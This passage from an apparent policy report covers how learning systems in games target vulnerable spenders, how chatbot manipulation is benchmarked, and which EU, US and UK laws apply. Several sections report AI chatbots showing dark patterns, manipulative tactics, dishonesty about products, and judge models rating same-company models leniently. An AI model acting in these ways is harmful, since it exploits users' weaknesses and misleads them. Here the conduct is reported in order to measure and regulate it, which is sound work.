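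Simulated players are useful for finding failures before a release. If a chatbot offers more credit to a simulated player who says they cannot pay the rent, the company should fix the chatbot, no matter how many real players would have accepted the offer.

### Benchmarks for manipulative chatbots

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks so that researchers can compare the results. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, including favoring the developer's own products and posing as the user's friend. Other language models judged the replies. On average, the 14 models tested showed the targeted pattern 48% of the time, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%.

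The prompts were meant to provoke bad behavior, so the 48% is not the rate in ordinary conversations. Each test was also a single prompt and reply, while a sales chatbot can try to persuade someone for weeks. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they left out nagging and "confirmshaming" (making people feel bad for saying no), both of which a game's sales chatbot could well use.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, 200 of them about consumer advice, a model talks with a simulated user for four turns. A hidden instruction sets the model's main goal, and a judge scores the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, such as false urgency, emotional blackmail and false claims of authority. Changing the hidden instruction strongly affected how manipulative DeepSeek-V3.2 was, so auditors have good reason to ask for the instructions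 a company actually uses.

*CogManip* used GPT-4o both to play the user and to judge the conversations. Four of the five most capable models had high manipulation scores, and the exception was GPT-5.4, which, like GPT-4o, is made by OpenAI. GPT-5.4 may really manipulate less, but a model can be too lenient when it judges other models from the same company. In *DarkBench*, Gemini rated Gemini models as less biased toward Google's products than the other judges did. A judge from another company would make the GPT-5.4 result more convincing. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests models as judges of conversations with AI companions.

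#### Does a good score carry over to sales?

A model that behaves well in one setting may not in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including bargaining, debate and sales. They ranked the models by how often they manipulated when the instructions allowed it. Across the first five settings, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.055, which is close to zero. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. With only six models, a correlation between any two settings could easily be due to chance, but the results don't support judging a sales chatbot by its debate score.

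The sales test is a good model for auditors because it needs no AI judge. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions about a product, and a program checks the answers against a record of the product's features and defects. Product quality affected the models' honesty far more than the instructions or rewards did. A game audit should therefore include bad-value offers, such as a draw with a 0.3% chance of the prize the player wants, and check whether the chatbot states the odds correctly.

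#### Counting tactics or measuring their effect

Benchmarks count how often a model behaves manipulatively, but that behavior may not influence people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and others read cards arguing for one side. Participants could then commit part of a bonus payment, for example by investing it.

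One version of the model had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, while another had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or got them to act. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

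An auditor who only counted tactics would have rated the first version as much more harmful. That rating may be fair if manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, as Akbulut and colleagues argue. But the second version shows that a low count does not mean a small effect on behavior. The results also differed between topics and countries, and the experiments did not cover games, so they are a weak guide to how games affect players.

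Auditors also need to test the product that customers use. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), most research on AI shopping advice has used developer interfaces, while consumer versions may come with hidden instructions and extra tools. In the bookshop experiment described earlier, the same models sold aggressively or stayed neutral depending on their instructions, so testing them without those instructions would not have shown which version shoppers were getting.

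### Can researchers get the companies' data?

Only companies have the records of offers and purchases that the strongest tests need, and outside access to platform data has been shrinking. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) points out that X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check whether new protections for teenagers work.

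Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, including harm to minors and to people's well-being. In July 2025, the EU adopted the procedure for requesting non-public data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) gives late February 2026 as the expected date of the first decisions.

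Researchers could request public data earlier, and their experience has been discouraging. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, and warns that the data researchers receive can differ from what users see. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to improve access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

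When offers are private, researchers must justify the data they ask for even though they may not know what the company records. *Puppets or partners* (2026) notes that the procedure for requesting data also leaves open which categories of data a platform must provide. For an adaptive monetization system, a useful minimum would be each offer a player saw, the alternatives, the chance the system gave each one of being shown, and what the player did next.

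Kleffmann (2026) reports in *European Commission Designates Roblox as Very Large Online Platform (DSA)* that Roblox is the first game to fall under these rules. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Roblox has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Publishers below the threshold do not have to comply. Roblox already runs price tests for its creators, so its data could answer some of this field's questions.

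Very large platforms must also publish risk assessments and independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that these documents do not establish whether users are safe. Audits can still contradict a company, as when the auditor FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to check ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The repeat finding suggests that a bad audit alone may not change what a company does.

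### Would finding at-risk users help companies exploit them?

A list of players who struggle to stop spending would help a researcher protect them, but it would also help anyone who wanted to sell them more. If companies had to screen players for gambling problems, some might use the answers to target their offers. This is a particular danger for children, whose data has stricter protection under privacy law.

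However, refusing to collect the information would leave the auditor without it and would not remove the danger, because a learned policy can already identify these players from their purchases.

Companies and auditors can also keep questionnaire answers separate from the publisher's data on offers and purchases. A university could run the questionnaire with players' consent and hold the answers, while the publisher supplies its data under random codes. The university would join the records and return only group results, such as the rate of overspending with and without personalization, so the publisher would not learn which players were at risk.

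In the sample-size example, the test needs only about 1,400 of the 100,000 at-risk users in a game with 10 million players. Researchers could recruit many of the 1,400 through treatment services or among players who had asked for spending limits. These volunteers have already recognized a problem, so the result might not hold for at-risk users who haven't.

Some tests need no sensitive data. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes how researchers studied YouTube in Kyrgyzstan with test accounts instead of monitoring children. An inspector with a copy of the system's policy could also run it on invented records. These methods can show that a system sends more chests to people who buy at night, but not how many of those people are harmed.

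Group results can reveal sensitive information too. If a report showed that at-risk players responded most to offers after a defeat, a publisher could use the finding to time its offers to them. An auditor could publish only whether the added harm exceeded a set limit and give the details to the regulator. Other researchers could then check less of the analysis, so the regulator would need enough expertise to review it.

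## Which laws already reach systems that adapt to each user, and which are proposed?

Even with evidence that a policy harms players, a regulator can act only if the policy also breaks a law. The easiest way to compare what the main laws cover is to apply each one to the same case.

Suppose a contextual bandit chooses a game's offers to maximize revenue per player over seven days. It learns to show a $50 chest, on sale for ten minutes, to players who have just lost a match and have previously made several purchases within an hour. No employee chose these players. As in the earlier example, this signal picks out 70% of the players with poor control over their spending and 10% of the rest. Therefore, seven in every 16 people who see the chest have poor control, and they supply about 96% of its revenue.

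The chest costs every player the same, the shop publishes the odds, and the timer is real. EU consumer law already bans false claims that an offer is about to end, but that ban does not cover a real timer. Any complaint has to be about which players the system selects and when it shows them the offer.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

The EU's AI Act has banned a short list of AI practices since February 2025. Two of the bans concern influence over behavior, and a regulator has to prove every element of a ban to enforce it.

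| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behavior | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Materially distorts it |
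| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect, so a publisher can't defend itself by saying it only wanted revenue. But the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The bandit is covered because it learns from data, but the difficulty rule in the puzzle game experiment probably would not be, because the company's staff wrote it. A publisher might copy what a bandit had learned into a fixed rule and argue that the Act no longer applied.

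Under Article 5(1)(a), the dispute would be over whether timing an offer for a moment of frustration is manipulative, since the chest is neither subliminal nor deceptive. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it. But the Act's preamble protects common commercial practices that comply with other laws, and the publisher could point out that many games sell boosters after a loss.

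Article 5(1)(b) fits better if the player is a child. The Commission's examples of banned systems include a game that analyzes children's individual behavior and gives them personalized, unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively. The chest is a purchase rather than a reward for playing, but it exploits much the same weakness.

Adults have less protection. A diagnosed gambling disorder might count as a disability, and the guidelines also cover some temporary situations, such as heavy debt. They exclude loneliness and grievances because anyone can experience them. Frustration after a lost match would presumably be excluded for the same reason, even though the bandit has learned to make offers at that moment.

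The bandit's records would help to prove that the chest changed what players did, because its random offers allow the comparison described earlier. But that comparison shows only that the chest caused purchases, as any successful advertisement does. The regulator would need other evidence, such as interviews with buyers, that the chest distorted players' decisions.

Significant harm may be the hardest element to prove. In the earlier example, players with poor control spent an average of $1.50 each time they saw the chest. One offer a day would cost them about $45 a month, which is most of what the typical paying pupil in the Austrian survey had to live on. The same amount may not be significant for an adult with a salary. The guidelines consider how severe and lasting the harm is and whether it builds up over time, so a year of records would make a stronger case than a single purchase.

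A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These penalties have applied since August 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act, mainly by delaying the rules for high-risk systems, but left both bans unchanged.

### Existing consumer law and the Digital Services Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive selling. One sign of aggressive selling is that a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. A lost match is very unlikely to be that serious. The publisher could also argue that it didn't know about any player's difficulties, because the bandit algorithm never labeled anyone as vulnerable.

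Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. An online platform in this sense makes its users' content available to the public, which Roblox does but a single-player puzzle game does not.

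Courts have sometimes applied these laws together, as the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg in Germany did in February 2025 when it applied Article 25 and German unfair competition law to the sale of ticket insurance. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court objected to a combination of slanted wording, repeated prompts and a misleading label on the button for refusing. Highlighting the offer in color would not have been enough by itself. On that reasoning, a chest that reappears after every defeat would be easier to challenge than one that appears once.

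EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission existing law already addresses such harms. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design, but points out that these practices have spread anyway, partly because regulators need a complex legal assessment to prove each one unfair.

### Article 10: manipulative interfaces

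The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt, would extend the DSA's ban to every trader with an online interface. Article 10 would bar traders from designing, organizing or operating an interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. An annex lists ten practices that would always be unlawful, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

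Article 10 is the part of the proposal that best fits the chest. The window looks the same to everyone, so any manipulation lies in how the publisher *operates* it. A regulator would not have to prove significant harm or show that a buyer was vulnerable, and the article would cover a rule written by staff as well as one learned from data. If the game showed the chest again each time a player closed it, the annex might apply. Otherwise the regulator would have to show that the timing was manipulative under the general ban, and the publisher would reply that a discount after a defeat is ordinary selling.

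DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) had recommended a more direct test, under which a trader would breach its professional duties by exploiting consumers' "digital vulnerability". That test would suit the case better, because the dispute would be about whom the system profits from rather than how a window looks.

### Articles 12 and 13: profiled advertising and personalized prices

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health records. It is unclear whether an offer in a game's own shop counts as advertising. If it does, the publisher could not use the bandit to show the chest to a player whose account lists their age as 14.

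The ban on using sensitive data might help some adults. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be sensitive if it reveals protected information indirectly, and a long record of late-night purchases might reveal an addiction. But a bandit algorithm can respond to three purchases in an hour without inferring anything about the player's health. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment went further, with a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, a description that fits the chest almost exactly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban is missing from Article 12.

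Article 13 would bar a trader from using profiling to set an individual price for someone it knows, with the same degree of certainty, to be a minor or vulnerable, if that price would probably harm them. The chest costs everyone $50, so Article 13 would not apply to it. It could apply if the bandit also learned to charge some players $60, but only if the publisher knew with that certainty that those players were minors or vulnerable.

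### How certain is "reasonable certainty"?

The phrase comes from the DSA's ban on profiled advertising to minors, and in February 2026 CERRE recommended using it in the new Act too. Neither Article 12 nor Article 13 requires a trader to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. As with the loot box rules, this could reward publishers for not checking ages.

The proposal attaches no percentage to the phrase. Suppose, for illustration, that it meant 90%. In the case above, the signal is seven times as common among players with poor control as among others (70% against 10%). Since those players are 10% of the total, the odds that someone who sees the chest has poor control are

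(0.1 / 0.9) × 7 = 7/9

or about 44%. To reach 90%, the signal would have to be 81 times as common among them. It could then pick out no more than about nine in every 1,000 ordinary players by mistake.

The one-in-six share at which the chest starts to earn more than the $5 bundle is much easier to reach. The signal only has to be 1.8 times as common among players with poor control as among other players. A learned policy can therefore profit from vulnerable players long before the publisher knows with any certainty who they are.

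The proposal's effect depends on whether the publisher has to know that a particular player is vulnerable or only that a group includes vulnerable players. If it has to know about a particular player, it can truthfully say that it was unsure about every one. In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), Elisa Rudolph, a lawyer for the German online retailers' association, adopts the group reading and complains that traders would have to prove they did not know that an advertising audience *included* vulnerable customers. Among any ten players who see the chest, the chance that at least one has poor control is 1 − (9/16)¹⁰, or 99.7%. The individual reading would allow nearly every such system and the group reading would prohibit nearly all of them, so Parliament and the Council ought to settle the point in the text.

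Requiring publishers to find out who is vulnerable would have a drawback, because they would have to collect more sensitive data. European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal's organization, opposes the spread of age checks and would rather ban harmful practices for everyone (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*).

#### Who would count as vulnerable?

Article 5(3) of the proposal defines vulnerability by disability, age, credulity or any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. This is an improvement for someone who has just lost a job, but the requirement of gravity would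 probably exclude ordinary tiredness or frustration. If vulnerability has the same meaning in Article 13, many of the players with poor control would not be legally vulnerable, even if the publisher knew all about them.

### Article 17: an off switch for compulsive features

Article 17 would require services to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. Those interactions might include a companion app's teaser at the end of a chat. Stanciuc reports that the rule covers features designed or reasonably foreseen to have this effect. Foreseeability matters for learned policies because a publisher could foresee the effect from its own test results without intending it.

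The chest is a doubtful fit because it encourages compulsive buying more than compulsive use. The Commission could add more features. If the chest's contents are random, players could in any case switch it off under Article 15, the loot box rule described earlier.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban such features for children altogether. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

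The Commission considered having these features off by default for adults too. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea partly because the change would disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that an off switch leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, makes the same objection. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens, expects a new "stupid cookie banner", with users clicking through choices each time they open an app.

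Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that many adults like these features, such as streaks that help them exercise or learn a language, and that the switch would have to be very visible. Her point is fair for streaks but less convincing for the chest, whose revenue comes almost entirely from people who find it hard to stop. Those players would have to find the switch in a calm moment and then leave it alone after a defeat.

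In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features. That figure leaves out respondents who opposed any action, so it does not represent the public.

### Circumvention and AI agents

Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's new digital rules. A bandit algorithm could easily learn such conduct. If the publisher used it to choose where to place the off switch, or when to invite players to turn the chest back on, it would find the choices that led the fewest people to stop buying. A regulator could object under Article 29 even if the switch technically worked.

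The proposal leaves open whether a publisher could defend the chest against a complaint by citing the opt-out switch. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features with an opt-out might still be unlawful under the ban on manipulative interfaces, and wants the text to make this clear.

Breaking any of the new rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. However, the large fines depend on a separate reform of consumer law enforcement (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*).

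The proposal also contains rules on AI agents that act for consumers, including shopping agents, which Dolejš mentions in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. These rules would be relevant to a player who used an agent to buy items, but the bandit acts for the publisher. Sibony and colleagues consider it an open question whether the Act would protect consumers well when they deal with AI agents.

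### American rules on algorithmic pricing

Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice must read, in capital letters, "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1,000. Before the requirement took effect, a federal judge rejected a retail association's argument that the law violated free speech.

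The $50 chest would need no notice, because its price does not vary. If the bandit offered some players the same chest for $35, the publisher would have to show the notice but could keep charging players different prices. Players would not learn from the notice whether they were paying more or less than others, or why they were shown the chest.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts competitors' use of shared pricing software to coordinate what they charge. It does not address a publisher training a bandit algorithm on its own players, which involves no coordination with competitors.

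The Federal Trade Commission has studied prices tailored to individuals but has not made rules about them. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to explain how they use personal data. In early findings published in January 2025, its staff reported that a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements could influence the price or offer that person sees, and that the companies studied had at least 250 clients.

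The FTC can also act against unfair practices in general if it shows a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In 2022 Epic Games, the publisher of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons to charge players for things they had not meant to buy. A player who buys the chest does mean to buy it, at least at that moment, so the FTC would have to argue that someone with poor control cannot reasonably avoid a purchase that the system timed for when they were least able to resist.

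### What gambling companies must do for customers at risk

British gambling law takes nearly the opposite approach to "reasonable certainty". The Gambling Commission, which licenses betting and casino companies, requires online operators to look for customers who may be at risk. Operators must monitor at least how much customers spend, their spending patterns, how long they gamble and their use of tools such as deposit limits.

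Once an operator finds strong signs of harm, it must stop marketing to the customer and block them from taking up new bonuses. It must automate these steps so they happen quickly, then have a person review each case. Since February 2025, operators must also check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days. A player who bought four or five $50 chests in a month would reach about that level.

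The bandit uses much the same information to encourage spending. It makes another offer after several purchases within an hour, whereas the same pattern in a betting account might oblige the operator to stop making offers. The operator also cannot avoid responsibility by choosing not to monitor its customers, although a publisher perhaps could under Articles 12 and 13.

Under this duty, operators decide for themselves what counts as a strong sign of harm, so they have an incentive to set a high threshold, and some have failed to check at all. In 2023, companies in the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million after the Gambling Commission found, among other failures, that one new customer was able to spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks.

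None of these duties apply to the chest, because British law does not treat it as gambling if its contents stay in the game. The table shows how each law would apply to two players who see the chest.

| Law | A 14-year-old whose age is on record | An adult with poor control whom nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Could ban the offer if significant harm is likely | Could ban it only if the timing is manipulative and significant harm is likely |
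| DSA, Article 25 | Could apply if the game is an online platform | Same |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Bans the offer if the timing is manipulative | Same |
| Article 12 (proposed) | Bans it if a shop offer is advertising | Misses it unless the profiling uses sensitive data |
| Article 13 (proposed) | Misses it at a single price, but bans a harmful personalized one | Misses it, probably even at a personalized price |
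| Article 17 (proposed) | The KIDS Act would ban such features | Provides an off switch if the chest encourages compulsive use |
| New York's pricing law | Misses it, but requires a notice for a personalized price | Same |
| FTC's power over unfair practices | Could apply if the injury is substantial and hard to avoid | Same |
| British gambling duties | Miss it because the chest is not gambling | Same, though a betting company would have to look for signs of harm |

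## Which rules would work against a system that keeps changing?

Most of the laws in the previous section apply to a specific feature, such as a random draw, a misleading button or a personalized price. When a law bans one feature, a company that wants to maximize revenue switches to the most profitable one that is still legal, and a learning system makes that switch automatically.

Suppose a bandit algorithm can make three offers to players with poor control over their spending. A $50 chest with random contents earns $1.50 per player, a $50 bundle with fixed contents and the same countdown earns $1.40, and a $5 bundle earns $0.50. If a law bans the random chest, the publisher removes it from the list and the algorithm switches to the $50 bundle, without anyone at the company having to look for a loophole. These players then spend only 7% less. The ban helps them only if the substitute does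 less harm, but the algorithm selects the substitute by revenue.

A chatbot has far more substitute tactics because it can write any text. The simulated booking assistant described earlier, for example, stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips.

### What games sold alongside or instead of loot boxes

Human designers have been making similar moves for years. In France, *Counter-Strike* has a scanner that shows players what is in a case before they pay. The scanner became the only way to open cases in Germany on March 16, 2026, according to Mein-MMO's *Counter-Strike 2 reveals the contents of your crates before you open them*. Valve made a similar change for Dutch players of *Dota 2*. According to Kotaku Australia, one of them reported that the opening animation was gone and that players could no longer open several boxes at once. Those two changes probably made the boxes less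 exciting and slower to buy, which may matter more than the preview.

Valve has since added a product that shows players an item before they buy it. Dust2.us' *Here's how CS2's Genesis Uplink Terminals work* explains that *Counter-Strike 2* players can get a "terminal" among their random weekly rewards, and they can also buy one on Valve's market, according to TheGamer. A computer-controlled arms dealer then offers skins from a set of 17, one at a time, and the player can refuse up to five times. If all 17 were equally likely, the chance of seeing a particular skin in five offers would be a little over a quarter. Some skins cost more than $1,000. A second terminal appeared in March 2026, around the time of the American lawsuits, according to Geek Vibes Nation.

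PC Gamer quotes a critic who thinks Valve wants to avoid loot box rules while keeping the fear of missing out and the compulsive appeal. The critic is an outsider guessing at Valve's motives, and Valve still sells its cases. The terminal is better for players in one respect, because they know what they are buying and what it costs. But chance still decides what they can buy, and a loot box law might not apply to the terminal.

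Battle passes, usually sold at a fixed price for a season, are a more common alternative. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) describes them as the technique that spread through the industry after loot boxes, and says they rely more on fear of missing out and social pressure than on chance. *Pay to (Not) Play* (2023) reports that a pass in *Clash of Clans* cost $4.99 in 2020, about a twenty-fifth of the price of other content that speeds up progress. But the publisher can earn more later, because people who buy the pass tend to stay longer and may pay to skip the repetitive parts.

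It is unclear how much of this spread was due to regulation. At least 28 of the 40 South Korean games that Lee and colleagues examined had both loot boxes and battle passes, so the pass had not replaced loot boxes in those games. Battle passes may be less harmful than loot boxes, since fixed-price purchases did not predict later gambling in Brooks and Clark's study.

### Six kinds of rule

| Rule | Can a regulator check it? | Can an optimizer get round it? | Cost to users who come to no harm | More surveillance? |
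|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named design | Yes, by playing the game | Easily, with a similar design | They lose the design | Only if it depends on age |
| Limit on data | With access to the system's inputs | Yes, if other data predict the same thing | Fewer personal discounts, less relevant offers | No, it reduces it |
| Limit on the objective | With access to code and company records | Yes, through a related objective | Small | Only if the publisher must identify at-risk users |
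| Spending cap | Yes, from payment records | Not within one game | High for willing big spenders, none for most others | Yes, if it covers several games or depends on age |
| Off switch or protective default | Yes, though prominence is a matter of judgment | By hiding the switch or nagging | One extra choice | No, unless it depends on age |
| Duty to test and report | With access to the data | By running weak tests | Small, unless costs lead to fewer games | Yes, for the players in the test |

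#### Bans on a named design

Japan banned complete gacha this way. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban loot boxes for minors and ten manipulative interface practices in the same way.

The proposal addresses substitution in two ways. It would ban related designs together, such as loot boxes and pay-to-win purchases for minors, and it would let the Commission add to the list of banned interfaces. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and would extend it to the whole blacklist of unfair practices, including offline ones. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over the limits of this power, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council. Even an undisputed addition would probably take months, whereas Google's ready-made bandit algorithm takes about two weeks to explore its options.

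Lawmakers could instead describe an effect. King and colleagues cite a 2018 definition of predatory monetization as purchasing systems that "disguise or withhold the true long-term cost" until players have committed themselves financially and psychologically. This definition could cover a cheap battle pass that leads to expensive skips as well as a loot box. But regulators would have to investigate each game, and publishers could not be sure in advance what was legal. Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026) reports that Todd Green, president of the publisher King, already complains that companies will struggle to tell whether ordinary progression features fall under the Act.

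Named bans therefore work best for designs that are easy to recognize and that few players would miss, such as countdowns to invented deadlines.

#### Limits on the data

In 2015 an anonymous producer of free-to-play games said the company looked at the linked Facebook pages of its most active players and made items to suit them, such as ones in the colors of their favorite sports team. King and colleagues recount this as a rare disclosure from inside the industry. A law could stop this practice by barring publishers from using data from outside the game. The Commission proposes narrower limits, on profiling minors and on using sensitive data for advertising.

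Data from inside the game are harder to restrict. In the earlier example, a signal was worth using once it was 1.8 times as common among players with poor control as among others. If a publisher could no longer count purchases within an hour, late-night play or how fast a player restarts after a defeat might also meet that threshold. *The Ethics of AI in Games* also points out that data about emotions have less legal protection than other personal data, although a record of play can reveal frustration.

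A stricter law would list the data a system *may* use, such as language, device and current level, and ban the use of any other data. Some players would lose discounts that let them afford items, but publishers would have less reason to track people, an advantage none of the other five rules has.

#### Limits on the objective

The Act's articles on interfaces, advertising, personalized prices and games do not limit what a system may maximize. Domínguez de Olazábal nearly asks for such a limit, arguing that people can enjoy a service without wanting companies to keep testing how to hold them online longer than they intend. OpenAI says it already follows such a limit voluntarily by not optimizing ChatGPT for time spent.

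A law could forbid publishers from training a system to raise spending by minors or at-risk users. Publishers could count those users' purchases as zero in training, but this fails if they can identify only some of them. Suppose a publisher has identified half of the players with poor control. Among the players that the earlier signal picks out, the chest still brings in $0.36 per player in counted revenue, compared with $0.25 for the $5 bundle, because purchases by the unidentified at-risk players still count. The system would therefore keep showing the chest to the whole group. The law would also have to require standard offers for the at-risk players the publisher has identified, and those it hasn't identified would still be unprotected.

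A limit that applies to every player can work without identifying those with poor control. Suppose the system may count at most $15 per player per month toward its objective, although the publisher keeps whatever players spend. The sale of a $50 chest then counts as $15. For players with poor control, offering the chest is worth 3% × $15 = $0.45, which is less than the $0.50 from the bundle. The objective no longer favors the chest for any player, and once a player has spent $15, further sales that month add nothing to it. The right limit would differ between games. In this one, any limit above $16.67 would make the chest the better choice for the system again.

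The main difficulty is enforcement. A publisher could get around the limit by training the system on clicks or playing time that predict large purchases. Its staff could also optimize for total revenue by comparing two versions of the system and keeping the one that earned more. The limit would have to cover those decisions too, and a regulator would need company records to check them. An inspector with a copy of the policy could at least see whether it still sent the most expensive offers to the players who had spent the most.

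#### Spending and time caps

Based on their simulation, Amano and Simonov favored caps over a ban. A cap also directly limits how much a player can lose, an advantage that matters more as systems improve. However persuasive the next design is, a player with a $100 monthly cap cannot lose more than $100 a month in that game.

It is hard to set one spending cap for everyone. Many adult collectors would find €50 a month absurdly low, but that was the entire monthly budget of the typical paying pupil in the Austrian survey. Adults can also fairly ask why the law should limit what they spend on games when it doesn't limit what they spend on concerts. A default cap that adults could raise after a wait of, say, three days would meet much of this objection. Collectors could still spend more, but a player who had just lost a match could not raise the cap immediately.

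If each game has its own spending cap, someone who plays four games with $100 monthly caps can still spend $400 a month. Only an app store or payment company could apply one cap across games, and it would have to link each person's purchases. A lower cap for children would require age checks.

Time caps fit this problem less well, since long play is often harmless and most players pay nothing. The caps might raise spending in some games, because players with less time to earn progress would have more reason to buy it.

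#### Off switches and protective defaults

The Commission proposes off switches, which critics such as Domínguez de Olazábal consider too weak. If few people change their settings, a protective default would protect far more players. For example, if only one player in ten ever changes them, an off switch can protect at most 10% of players, whereas a feature that is off by default stays off for at least 90%.

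Defaults can annoy people who want the feature, especially if every game asks them about it. Domínguez de Olazábal warns that companies could make the controls so tiresome that people blame the law, as they did with cookie banners, and politicians then weaken it. A single setting on the phone or console that every game had to follow would avoid most of those prompts. The Act's ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision would also help once a player had said no.

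Petrov notes that it is unclear whether turning virtual currency off by default for minors only stops new purchases or also blocks the existing balance. If it blocks the balance, a child could be unable to spend currency the family has already paid for.

#### A duty to test and report

*Commission Publishes DFA Consultation Summary Report* states that surveys tested the idea of a "fairness by design" duty before the proposal appeared. Companies would have had to assess their interfaces, recommendation systems and algorithms in advance. Because the duty applies to any system a company uses, it would cover new designs that no lawmaker had thought of.

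Companies could meet such a duty with tests too small to detect harm, so it matters who has the burden of proof. Suppose that in the earlier game, where 1% of players overspend, the law allows a rise of at most 0.05 percentage points. A company tests 100,000 players per group and finds no difference, but the margin of error is about 0.09 points, so the true rise could still be above the limit. The company passes if a regulator has to prove harm, but if the company has to prove that the rise is within the limit, it fails and must run a larger test.

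A company would need at least 300,000 players per group. If it tested only players known to be at risk, for whom the equivalent limit is five points, it would need about 280 per group. Reversing the burden of proof therefore gives companies a reason to look for harm among the people most likely to suffer it. The consent and data safeguards described earlier would apply.

The duty to test could apply only to companies that personalize offers or supply the software for it. A studio that makes everyone the same offers has no learned policy to test. A small studio that rents a bandit algorithm could never find 300,000 players for its own test, but it could rely on one that the vendor runs across many games.

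#### Which rules work together?

The counted-revenue limit and the default spending cap compensate fairly well for each other's weaknesses. The limit removes much of the system's incentive to target big spenders, but it is hard to check. The cap is easy to check and still works if the publisher evades the limit. Neither requires a list of at-risk players. Tests could then show whether serious harm remains below the cap, as it might for a child who spends €40 that the family needs.

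No publisher is known to have tried this combination. The argument for it rests on simple models and one simulation, so a trial in a few games should come before a general law.

### The case against new rules

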